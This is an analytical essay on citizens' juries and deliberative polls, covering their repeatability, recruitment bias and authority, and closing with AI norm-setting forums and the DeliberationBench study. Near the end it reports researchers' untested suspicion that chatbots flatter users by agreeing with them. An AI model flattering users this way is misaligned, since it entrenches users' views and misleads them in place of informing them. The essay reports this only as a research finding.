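Both juries became more willing to share, with "yes" answers rising from 44 to 67 percent on the first and from 39 to 60 percent on the second. But the juries ended with opposite majorities on local authorities and on the private company. The average gap between them was 2.7 jurors before deliberation and 2.4 afterward. Two random draws of 17 people would differ by roughly that much, so the juries agreed about as well as groups this small could be expected to.

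The two juries on medical AI in Manchester and Coventry also followed identical programs. Van der Veer and colleagues report that the juries voted similarly in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, on shortlisting job applicants, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the one with medium accuracy and a partial explanation. This difference is larger than chance usually produces, but it isn't visible in the combined figure of 20 votes out of 36 for that system.

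Four Australian juries show how changing the witnesses might matter. In *Community perspectives on the benefits and risks of technologically enhanced communicable disease surveillance systems*, Degeling, Carter and colleagues (2020) asked juries in New South Wales how far health authorities should go in using the genetic sequences of germs to track outbreaks. The most far-reaching option was to link the sequences to patients' medical, location and social media data for routine surveillance. All nine jurors in western Sydney chose it, as did 10 of 14 in Wollongong, 8 of 14 in Tamworth and 4 of 11 in eastern Sydney.

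Because jurors had asked for more information, the researchers added a talk on research ethics for the second jury and one on data security and privacy for the third. Support fell as juries heard more about the risks, which suggests that the new talks had an effect. But the last two juries saw the same recorded talks and still voted differently, and with so few jurors the difference could be due to chance. The juries agreed much more on the basic question. All but one of the 48 jurors wanted to let researchers use the sequences for public health research, with or without the surveillance system.

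*Sharing administrative health data with private industry* reports that two other Australian juries also made similar recommendations, although the strength of their support varied widely. The six American panels on human enhancement agreed on much too, but their members had met one another in online sessions, so the panels weren't independent.

The Citizens' Initiative Review has repeated one design more often than most forums have. Organizers held at least fifteen Reviews between 2010 and 2018, and researchers asked the panelists to rate each one. But each panel studied its own ballot measure, on subjects from marijuana to rent control, and organizers also shortened the process from five days to about four to save money. Comparing the Reviews can show whether the design gives people a similar experience each time, but not whether a second panel on rent control would agree with the first.

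### The same jury, without knowing it

A different test is to have the same people decide again. Normally they would remember their first decision and try to be consistent with it. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) avoided this problem by having people deliberate online under pseudonyms. It then changed the pseudonyms and reconvened the same jury for a similar case, so the members didn't realize they had deliberated together before.

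According to a summary on the legal website JD Supra, 1,403 people took part in 259 online trials, and juries matched their earlier decision about 63 percent of the time. When Hu and colleagues combined the votes of people who had not deliberated together, the results matched about 46 percent of the time. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected early remarks to send the same jury in different directions.

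This is reassuring about the order of early remarks, though 63 percent is not high. Some of the changes may have been justified, because the cases were similar rather than identical. The experiment also doesn't show whether a jury of different people would agree.

Part of the consistency came from group polarization, as initial majorities grew into consensus. This makes a single jury more predictable, but it could drive two juries further apart. Suppose two juries of 15 each begin with a vote of 8 to 7, one for a congestion charge and the other against it. If discussion strengthens each majority, they might finish at 13 to 2 in opposite directions, and a difference of one person would look like a deep disagreement. Deliberative polls seem less prone to this, since their groups don't consistently polarize.

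### Who accepts, and who drops out

Organizers usually invite far more people than they need and draw the panel from those who say yes. The organizers of the Australian jury on AI in health care wrote to 6,000 households to recruit 30 people. Organizers then use quotas to make the panel resemble the population. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans, 12 to 20 undecided voters, and 30 to 36 people with a college degree.

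People who drop out can undo this work. Assos and colleagues examined 3 assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Dropping out was more common among the least educated, the young, racial minorities, Indigenous people and those in less stable housing. The researchers suggest that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope when, say, childcare falls through or an employer changes a shift.

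Many organizers keep alternates ready, but they must choose them before they know who will drop out. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each panelist's chance of leaving. They then simulate many possible sets of dropouts and pick the alternates who would, on average, best restore the quotas. In tests on data from real assemblies, this method kept panels more representative than the usual methods did, with fewer alternates.

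Quotas can correct only for characteristics that organizers measure. Suppose that 20 percent of a town's residents feel strongly about wind farms. If 10 percent of them accept an invitation to discuss the subject, but only 2 percent of everyone else do, people with strong feelings will make up 56 percent of the volunteers. Quotas for age, sex and education will hardly change that share if people with strong feelings are spread evenly across those groups.

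Organizers can hide the topic during recruitment so that interest in it has less effect on who volunteers. The Scottish recruiters invited people to "public conversations about environmental issues" and asked about wind energy among other topics, so that they could select people with a range of views. Even so, 38 of the 43 jurors who answered a question about the environment said they were fairly or very interested in it. Tully and colleagues set quotas for views on privacy as well as for age, gender, ethnicity and education. They recruited most of their jurors through a job website, where people probably volunteered more for the fee than out of concern about medical records. But people looking for work may be unusual in other ways.

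Recruiters can also depart from the lottery. Ballangé reports that several French members of the European Citizens' Panels, which discussed the future of the EU, had signed up through a consumer survey platform whose advertisement read "Share your opinion and travel in Europe". Ballangé describes these cases as marginal, but people who answer that advertisement probably like the EU more than those who ignore it.

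A second forum that recruited people the same way would have the same bias, so the two could agree and both be wrong about what the wider public would think.

### How organizers shaped the French climate convention

Organizers have even more influence when a forum writes its own proposals. The French government asked the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for Climate to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They could choose the measures but not the target. The organizers divided the members by lot into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. No group was assigned nuclear power, which supplies most of France's electricity, and it hardly figured in the proposals.

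Experts advised the groups as they developed their ideas, and a committee of lawyers helped turn the ideas into draft legislation. This help made the proposals more usable, but it also gave the experts and lawyers many chances to influence them. For example, a member who wanted to limit advertising for polluting cars would have needed a lawyer to say what counts as advertising and which cars to include.

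The citizens sometimes departed from what experts wanted. A planned rise in fuel taxes had set off the yellow vest protests in 2018, and the convention did not recommend a higher carbon tax, although many economists favor one. In the final vote, members adopted 149 proposals and rejected one, a 28-hour working week. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and other researchers who observed the convention concluded in 2022 that the organizers and experts had a significant influence but left the citizens free to choose.

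That conclusion could hold even if a second convention produced a very different list. There are hundreds of possible climate measures, so two groups with identical values might work on different ones. To find out whether the two conventions really disagree, organizers would have to ask both to vote on the same proposals, including those only one of them had thought of.

### When forums should disagree

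Disagreement between forums can have benefits. *Second-Order Diversity Revisited* (Abramson, 2014) recounts a similar argument about trial juries by the legal scholar Heather Gerken. If every jury mirrors the population, the same minority is outvoted every time, but if juries differ from one another, members of that minority sometimes get to decide. The drawback is that juries with different members may reach different verdicts in similar cases, which troubles most people because like cases should be treated alike.

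Gerken's argument is about how to share power, and it is less helpful when a forum is meant to discover what a whole population would think. Then it matters why forums disagree. If people in Aberfeldy accept wind farms because they have lived near one without trouble, and people in Helensburgh have had different experiences, each jury could be right about its own town. A national forum should then include people from both. But if the Helensburgh jury differed because a few supporters stayed at home, its verdict is poor evidence even about Helensburgh.

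Researchers can tell these cases apart by holding at least two forums in each town. If juries from the same town agree with each other but differ from those elsewhere, the towns probably differ. If juries from the same town disagree as much as juries from different towns, the disagreement comes from chance or from how organizers ran them. To find out which, researchers could change only the witnesses or the facilitator. The Tanzanian experiment on natural gas found no sign that facilitators had swayed participants.

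Very few researchers have repeated a forum with different citizens. Thompson and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of opinion change in citizens' juries looked at a single forum, so nobody knew whether another sample of citizens would have formed similar opinions. The existing repetitions mostly involve juries of fewer than 20 people, and several of them concern health data. Large citizens' assemblies are expensive, and a government that has just paid for one has little reason to pay for another that might contradict it.

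A cheaper option is to split one assembly of 100 into two separate panels of 50 with the same brief. Organizers could then see how much the result depended on the panel. But sampling error alone could easily make the two panels differ by up to about 20 percentage points, so only a larger gap would be a clear sign of some other difference between them.

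## When can a real forum stand in for an ideal one?

If the two halves of a split assembly reach nearly the same result, that result probably didn't depend much on which members were in which half. But both halves read the same briefing and the same people were missing from both, so they could agree and still be far from what an ideal discussion would have concluded, and nobody can hold that ideal discussion to check.

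Suppose a citizens' assembly of 100 votes 70 to 30 to close a city's center to private cars. A council member who says the city should follow the assembly could mean any of three things:

- Evidence: the vote indicates what residents would conclude in an ideal discussion.
- Authority: residents ought to accept the decision because of how the assembly reached it, even if they think it is wrong.
- Comparison: the assembly is a better guide than the alternatives, such as an opinion poll or the council's own debate.

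A decision can have authority without being good evidence of what ideal deliberation would conclude, as when people accept an election result although they think most voters knew too little. Good evidence also doesn't confer authority. Trejo-Mathys, in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, discusses the philosopher David Estlund's view that some people know more than others about what is politically right, but that this doesn't entitle them to make the laws. Similarly, a traffic engineer who could perfectly predict what residents would conclude would still lack the authority to close the streets. An assembly that is a poor guide to the ideal might still be better than a council whose members owe their seats to the owners of parking garages.

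### From good conditions to ideal ones

James Fishkin's case for deliberative polls supports the claim about evidence. He argues that if a random sample of the public gets balanced information and time to weigh it, its final opinions should show what the whole public would think given the same opportunity.

Luskin and colleagues expect this process to reduce the errors in people's opinions but not eliminate them, because a few days of discussion can hardly undo the effects of a lifetime. If they are right, a forum is better evidence of which way ideal deliberation would move opinion than of how far. If support for closing the streets rose from 40 to 55 percent, support after ideal deliberation would probably be above 55 percent, but nobody could say by how much.

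Fishkin infers from the sample what the public would think under the same conditions. Random sampling and repeated forums help with that inference, but not with the further inference to what the public would think under ideal conditions. For that, organizers need some reason to believe that the forum's remaining faults make little difference. Fishkin calls these faults "incompleteness" in a 1995 passage that Mutz (2008) quotes in *Is Deliberative Democracy a Falsifiable Theory?* He accepts that real forums must tolerate a great deal of it, and says that improving deliberation means making it more complete.

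Careful thought can't replace holding the forum because, as Habermas argued against Kant, nobody can fully imagine everyone else's situation. A planner who tries to imagine every resident's point of view may never think of a man who can't use the bus because his wheelchair is too wide for the door.

Every real discussion falls short of the ideal, so someone has to judge how the shortfall affected the result. In the Zeguo poll, for example, two-thirds of the participants were men. An official who believes that a group with more women would have rated sewage treatment even higher is partly reporting the poll and partly guessing. Estlund (2006), in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, concludes that the further a discussion falls short, the more its conclusions depend on the outlook of whoever interprets it, and the less legitimate those conclusions are. Habermas's argument is a good reason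 to hold a real discussion, but it doesn't show that the participants reached the verdict that an ideal discussion would.

### When fixing one fault makes things worse

Meeting more of the ideal conditions may not bring a forum's result closer to the ideal. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed, in their theory of the second best, that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make the outcome worse. Suppose a paint company with a monopoly pollutes a town's river. It keeps its prices high by making little paint, which also limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would make the market more competitive, as the economic ideal requires, but if nobody controls the pollution, the town could end up worse off.

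The same thing can happen in a forum. Suppose that in an ideal discussion 50 percent of residents would support closing the city center to cars. At the actual assembly, a slanted briefing adds 10 points to support. Opponents are more articulate and talk more, which subtracts 10. The table shows the result with and without each fault.

| | Opponents talk more | Equal speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted briefing | 50% | 60% |
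| Balanced briefing | 40% | 50% |

The assembly has unequal speaking time and a slanted briefing, but it reaches the ideal result of 50 percent support by luck, because the two faults offset each other. Equalizing only the speaking time would raise support to 60 percent, and correcting only the briefing would lower it to 40.

More generally, let B be the sum of all the errors in a forum's result, and let b be the error that organizers remove. Removing b changes the distance from the ideal from |B| to |B − b|, so it helps only if b has the same sign as B and is less than twice as large. In the example B is zero, so no single repair can help. If the articulate opponents had subtracted only 3 points, B would be 7. Correcting the briefing would reduce the distance from 7 points to 3, but equalizing speaking time would increase it to 10.

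Organizers seldom know that their errors cancel out, so the possibility is not a good excuse for leaving a slanted briefing alone. Suppose they know the briefing adds 10 points, but the other errors are equally likely to add 5 points or subtract 5. With the slanted briefing, the result is off by 15 points or by 5, an average of 10. With a balanced briefing, it is always off by 5. So it usually makes sense to fix a known fault when nobody can tell in which direction the others shift the result. When organizers have reason to think that two faults offset each other, they should try to fix both together.

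The example also assumes that errors simply add up. Mutz, however, expects the conditions of good deliberation to interact, so that giving reasons without civility might have worse results than not deliberating at all. Five people who give good reasons but insult one another could leave less willing to compromise than when they arrived.

The conditions can also conflict. In *Teoría democrática deliberativa y ciencia política empírica* (2019), a translation of a 2008 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson writes that trained facilitators can improve discussion and help people learn, but can also make participation less equal. Women's strong participation at the facilitated tables of the Irish constitutional convention suggests that this conflict isn't inevitable. Still, a forum that meets five of the six ideal conditions isn't necessarily closer to the ideal result than one that meets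 four.

The considerations a forum agrees are relevant may be more reliable than its vote. Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, imagines people on a beach forming a human chain to save a swimmer. They may disagree about whether the tallest person should go in front, but they all accept that height is relevant. A group can thus agree on which considerations count without agreeing on a decision. If a slanted briefing moved support for the street closure by 10 points, everyone might still agree that air quality and access for disabled people matter. But they could overlook other considerations if, for example, the briefing never mentioned shop workers who start before the first bus.

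### Should real institutions copy the ideal?

Estlund uses the theory of the second best to reject what he calls the "mirroring doctrine", the idea that real political discussion should resemble ideal deliberation as closely as possible. He attributes it to Cohen, who wrote that institutions should mirror the ideal procedure "so far as possible". Estlund would use the ideal to identify what has gone wrong, then look for ways to counteract the damage, even ones that move the discussion further from the ideal.

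If one person puts a gun to another's head during an argument, the other might restore some balance by drawing a gun too. The threat then has less effect on the outcome, but two people pointing guns at each other are not in an ideal speech situation. Estlund thinks that in ordinary politics, people whose views get too little attention because others have more money or power may use disruptive protest to be heard, but only to compensate for that imbalance. They can't go as far as driving the other side's view out of public awareness.

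One objection is that each side will retaliate and the conflict will escalate. Estlund answers that civil disobedience carries the same risk, and people have to weigh it case by case. A more serious difficulty is that people must know roughly how large a distortion is to counteract it by the right amount. Protesters who think the briefing added 30 points of support, when it added 10, may push the result too far the other way. Nearly everyone in a bitter dispute also believes the other side has the unfair advantage.

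Mini-publics are mostly exempt from this argument, because Estlund accepts mirroring for formal settings such as legislatures and town meetings. Such settings can come closer to the ideal than politics in general, and strict rules there do less harm because people can express themselves differently elsewhere. For example, a resident who isn't allowed to heckle a witness at the assembly can still march outside. His argument therefore supports rules of civility inside a forum, as long as the organizers don't expect the whole city to follow them.

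In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund again proposes starting from an ideal discussion and looking for ways to remedy or counteract departures from it. A forum's organizers could do this without disruption. If a landlords' association sends a professional lobbyist to a citizens' jury on rent control and the tenants send a volunteer, the organizers could give the volunteer extra time or help in preparing. This would break the rule of equal treatment, but it might bring the jurors closer to the conclusion they would reach if both sides made their case equally well.

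### Why should anyone outside the room accept the result?

In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2019), the philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the main argument against giving mini-publics authority. In her view, citizens govern themselves only if they can see the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. If they must accept a mini-public's decision without hearing the discussion, they are deferring blindly to other people. Voters can remove a council member who ignores them, but they have no such control over 100 residents chosen by lottery. Those residents may resemble the public when they arrive, but the event is meant to let them change their minds, so they may leave with different opinions. Lafont also points out in an essay that a procedure can be deliberative without being democratic.

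In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) replies that most deference isn't blind. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain because they judge that someone has to coordinate the evacuation and that the captain is best placed to do it. Similarly, people who didn't attend a deliberative poll can use their own judgment to decide how much to learn from it. They can check how many of the participants who initially shared their view changed their minds.

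Goodin's example is a deliberative poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants at first opposed letting Parliament choose the president by a two-thirds majority, because they thought this would put a politician in the job. They came to prefer it to a direct election after hearing that only political parties could afford a nationwide campaign, so an election was more likely to produce a party politician. Goodin thinks that viewers who shared the original worry and saw a television report on the poll could reasonably have changed their minds too. In November, about 55 percent of Australian voters rejected the proposal for a republic with a president chosen by Parliament.

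This way of learning from a forum depends on how members reached their final opinions. Suppose a woman opposes closing the city center because she drives her mother to the hospital there. If 40 members of a 100-person assembly opposed the closure at the start and 10 changed their minds, the final vote is 70 to 30 in favor, but most members who agreed with her still do. If 80 opposed it and 50 changed their minds, the vote is the same, but she has a much better reason to reconsider. She would also want to know whether those who changed their minds had relatives to drive. She can't learn any of this if the organizers publish only the final vote.

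Goodin agrees with Lafont that none of this justifies simply deferring to the forum's majority, which may consist of people with very different values. He also says that nobody may demand deference from citizens who aren't convinced by the argument for deferring. His reply therefore shows that people may reasonably trust a forum, but not that they have to obey it.

Goodin also points out that Lafont accepts laws that some citizens oppose, provided those citizens can effectively challenge the laws and demand a proper justification. Her objection is therefore strongest against a forum whose decisions bind everyone. It is much weaker against an assembly that advises an elected council, because the council has to defend the decision and residents can vote its members out.

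### People who can't take part

Organizers could invite our driver to the next assembly, but some of those affected can never attend. An assembly on storing nuclear waste will affect people who won't be born for centuries. Foreigners can speak for themselves, but a national forum on damming a river will probably not include farmers across the border who depend on the water.

Leaving out people affected by a decision weakens one of Habermas's main reasons for trusting discussion, which is that people will object when an argument ignores their interests. Repeating the forum won't reveal the problem, because every repetition leaves out the same people. A hundred assemblies could all agree to store waste in the cheapest container if none of them included the people that choice would harm.

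Estlund's description of the ideal allows "proxies" to speak for affected people who are missing. Organizers in the Japanese town of Yahaba tried something like this in 2015, when they asked some residents to discuss the town's future as if they were living in 2060. A proxy can at least raise an absent group's interests, but has to imagine what those people would say, which is the kind of thought experiment Habermas distrusted. A proxy for the farmers could phone them to check, but nobody in Yahaba could check with the residents of 2060.

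Leaving out affected people matters more for some questions than for others. Nearly everyone with a stake in a library's opening hours lives nearby, so a local forum might come fairly close to including them all. But most of the people affected by climate policy live abroad or haven't been born, so a forum's result is weaker evidence of what everyone affected would conclude, and it has little claim to authority over the people left out. Elections also leave most of them out, so this is not a reason to prefer an ordinary vote.

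### Can evidence refute the theory?

In 2008 Mutz, a political scientist, complained that supporters of deliberation could explain away almost any bad result. If a forum failed to make people more tolerant or better informed, supporters could say that the discussion hadn't been deliberative enough. Theorists disagree about what counts as deliberation. Some define good deliberation as the kind that has good effects, and under that definition no study could show that it has bad ones.

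Mutz recommends testing one or two conditions at a time against a particular outcome, such as whether civility makes people more willing to compromise. She takes a warning from research on prejudice. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between racial groups reduces prejudice if it meets four conditions. Other researchers added so many more that the theory seemed useless in practice, and many lost interest. Later work showed that contact could reduce prejudice even without Allport's original four, although they helped. Mutz fears that people will give up on deliberation for the same reason, without finding out which of its many supposed requirements matter.

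Thompson replied in the same journal volume that some of the theory's claims are moral judgments rather than predictions. Justifying a decision to the people who must live with it shows them respect, and no survey can prove that this respect has no value. Other claims, such as that deliberation makes people better informed, can be tested. He added that evidence of inequality in real meetings doesn't refute a theory meant to criticize such inequality. Habermas similarly treats contrary findings as signs of obstacles that researchers should investigate.

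Thompson is right about the moral claim, and it may give a forum some authority if its members treat one another as equals. But the claim about evidence is a prediction, so Mutz's complaint applies to it. Organizers can't let their opinion of a forum's result decide whether the forum was close enough to the ideal. They could avoid this by announcing in advance what would make them discount the result, such as one side getting less than a third of the witnesses' time. Habermas's reply is also reasonable if somebody then tests the obstacle's effect, as the Finnish researchers did when they compared groups with and without discussion rules and a facilitator.

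Mutz also doubts that even equal and respectful participants would be persuaded only by good arguments. She cites research in which people who claimed to have more arguments than someone else were more persuasive, even when both gave the same number. Thompson answers that no important theorist thinks only the message matters in real discussions. That may be so, but participants in an ideal forum would decide only on the merits of the arguments. The research therefore suggests that a real forum with fair rules and a balanced briefing could still reach a different result from an ideal one.

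A later article, *Should Deliberative Democrats Eschew Modernist Social Science*, raises the opposite worry. It argues that social scientists often explain behavior without referring to people's intentions, whereas deliberative democrats have to treat citizens as capable of reasoning. This is a fair warning against attributing every change of opinion to group pressure, but researchers can also study whether reasons changed people's minds, as several studies of deliberative polls have done.

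Mutz and Thompson largely agree that deliberation should be compared with the alternatives. Thompson says the basic question about equality is whether deliberative forums do better than other political processes, and Mutz wants researchers to compare deliberation with other ways of reaching the same goals. Fung (2007), in *Democratic Theory and Political Science*, sets a demanding version of this test. A conception of democracy passes if the institutions it recommends realize its values well, and better than any other feasible arrangement, across a wide range of problems. A city deciding whether to hold an assembly can ask the easier question of whether the assembly would do better than what the city would otherwise do.

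The answer depends on what the city wants. Mutz notes that an information campaign can inform people far more cheaply than a deliberative poll, but in the Tanzanian experiment, information alone had no detectable effect on opinions. A leaflet is enough if the council only wants residents to know when the streets will close. It won't show whether they would still oppose the closure after questioning the bus company and the shopkeepers, and an opinion poll will mostly record the views they already hold.

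## What happens when deliberation is used to set norms for AI?

AI companies have to settle questions that most people have never thought about, such as whether a chatbot may flirt with a user or use what the user told it last month. Meta and several other companies have run deliberative polls on such questions, while Anthropic and OpenAI have mainly collected people's opinions without having them discuss the questions together. Researchers have also begun using AI to mediate between people, and even to take their place.

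### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023 Meta held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part online over a weekend. Participants from each country deliberated separately. They discussed 38 proposals by video in small groups moderated by software. The table shows the percentage of participants who supported each of a selection of these proposals before and after deliberation.

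| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Remind users with every answer that they are talking to a bot | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
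| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

The most consistent large shift was against secretly using past conversations. Participants were willing to accept a lot as long as users knew about it. Some of the other changes came from undecided people forming an opinion. In Germany, for example, opposition to the proposal on romance stayed at about 50 percent, while support rose by as much as the share of people with no clear opinion fell.

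Some of the results are hard to reconcile. In Brazil, 78 percent wanted developers to train chatbots for friendly companionship but not romance, while 64 percent thought users should be free to interact with chatbots however they liked within the law. At least 42 percent must have supported both positions. A deliberative poll doesn't require participants to resolve such conflicts, so Meta would have to resolve them.

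Chang and colleagues are too confident that their results generalize to each country's population. They rely on the polling firm's weighting of the answers by characteristics such as age and education, but only 9 percent of the about 16,000 online panel members the firm surveyed ended up taking part. About 60 percent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas a Pew survey a few months later found that 23 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Users and nonusers mostly changed their minds in the same direction, though, so this bias may affect the direction of the shifts less than the final percentages.

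Meta chose the four countries, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing. All twelve topics concerned how chatbots should behave, not how quickly companies should release them or who should regulate them. After deliberating, more participants in every country thought AI had a positive impact. Among Americans, the share rose from 50 to 54 percent. Participants may have had good reasons, but they might have reached a different conclusion if a labor union had organized the forum.

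### Six companies and a county

In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a deliberative poll on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by making a purchase. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants liked agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to riskier uses if the agent needed their final approval. They wanted agents to ask about their culture and adapt to it, rather than guess it from their location or language.

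Outside groups vetted the briefing for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. One of them, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, was also advising the forum, according to the lab's announcement of the event. The 1997 American panel on telecommunications had a similar overlap between its steering committee and its experts.

Neither Meta's summary of the forum nor Stanford's mentions a product or policy that the companies changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the participants' views underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. That may be true, but a forum's influence is clearest when an organizer does something it hadn't planned to do. Zeguo's officials promised in advance to fund the projects residents rated highest, and the ratings surprised them. The summaries don't mention a similar promise by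 the companies.

Companies can ask broader questions. Meta held a separate forum on AI wearables in the same month, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) report includes a section on who should decide about the use of AI glasses in different places, which is a question about power as well as product design. The agenda can also come from a law. In October 2025 the Stanford lab held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

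New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a citizens' assembly that Snohomish County, Washington, held on how its own government should use AI. Over three weekends, 40 randomly selected residents spent a combined total of more than 1,000 hours on the assembly. They considered the accuracy and bias of AI systems, the environmental effects of data centers, and how AI could improve county services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

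The assembly was less than a tenth the size of the industry forum, so its votes are a less precise guide to public opinion. But its members came from the population that the county serves, and residents can vote out officials who ignore the recommendations. Users in India have no comparable power over Microsoft. However, a county can decide whether its staff use a chatbot but not how a company trains it. So far, the forums that answer to a clear public have dealt with the smaller questions.

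### Opinions without discussion

Other companies have sought public opinion without asking people to deliberate. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. A constitution here is a written set of principles that a company uses to train a model. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's but can't reply. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. The political theorist Hélène Landemore says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles.

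That shows public input can produce a usable model, but it doesn't show that the participants would still endorse their principles after hearing objections. The public input also had little visible effect on later policy. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

OpenAI's program Democratic Inputs to AI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the program, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do. In its later work on "collective alignment", OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible chatbot answers and explain their choices. It compared the results with its written rules for model behavior and revised some of the rules. This influenced company policy more directly than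 the industry forum seems to have, but the participants never talked to one another.

Surveys can also reach far more people than a citizens' assembly can. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. But everyone answered alone, so a user who had never considered how a chatbot's flattery might affect a lonely teenager wouldn't hear about it from the teenager's mother.

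### The case for a global assembly

In August 2026 Landemore proposed combining the two approaches in three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.
2. People from different countries would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
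3. Local and national citizens' assemblies would study the main issues in more depth, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

She starts with the fastest stage because there may not be time for the others. The result would not be legally binding, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that people could not easily check how a model had turned their answers into a draft. She also cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Some models were more secular or individualist than any of the societies surveyed. She replies that the slower stages would correct the first draft, as later generations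 corrected early democratic constitutions that excluded women. But the first draft may be hard to correct, because companies could train models on it before the assemblies met, and those models might then help facilitate the assemblies.

The post *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* raises a similar worry about holding a global assembly too early. A global climate assembly in the early 1970s might have treated air pollution as the urgent problem and left climate change for later, and governments could still be citing its conclusion. One remedy is to give every recommendation an expiry date, and another is to give assemblies tasks that suit them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests having them set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterward whether institutions acted legitimately.

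A month after her first proposal, Landemore (2026) proposed a more ambitious job for an assembly in an essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The heads of several leading AI companies had just called for slower development, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and the American and Chinese governments each have reason to fear giving the other an advantage. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave.

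Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang argue that outside evaluators could help by reporting what each company is doing, but that companies can't reassure their rivals with evaluators they hire and risk limits they set themselves. They want an assembly, independent of both companies and governments, that all sides could trust.

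This argument depends on what the companies and governments want. If racing against a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do best by racing whatever it expected its rival to do, and no assembly could persuade it to stop by reassuring it about the rival. Trust may also be hard to earn, because Chinese members might not feel free to criticize their government. If the US government suspected this, it would have little reason to rely on what they said.

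### Using deliberative polls to judge chatbots

Forums may also help developers judge how chatbots influence people. A chatbot that explains a tax proposal will probably change some users' opinions, and observers may disagree about whether it informed or manipulated them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing these changes with how participants' opinions change in deliberative polls. They argue that people with different politics could accept this comparison because it doesn't require them to agree on the right tax policy.

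The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel.

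Average opinions on the 65 proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the topic of conversation mattered. The six models had very similar effects.

The spread of opinions, however, rose by about 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. Suppose two people rate a proposal 3 and 7. After a deliberative poll they might be at 4.5 and 6.5, and after talking to chatbots at 3 and 8. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 either way, but only the poll brings them closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations.

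Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots flatter users by agreeing with them, but they didn't test this. It isn't certain that the conversations widened the spread, because the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Something other than deliberation may also have caused part of the narrowing in the polls, since opinions in Meta's 2023 poll converged even among people who took the survey twice without deliberating.

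The benchmark assumes that deliberative polls move opinions in a good direction. Evidence that these polls mostly avoid polarization and domination gives this assumption some support, but it doesn't show that participants ended up closer to their full-consideration attitudes. If a poll's briefing left out an important cost, a chatbot that mentioned it would score worse because it was more informative. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and recommend investigating large differences case by case.

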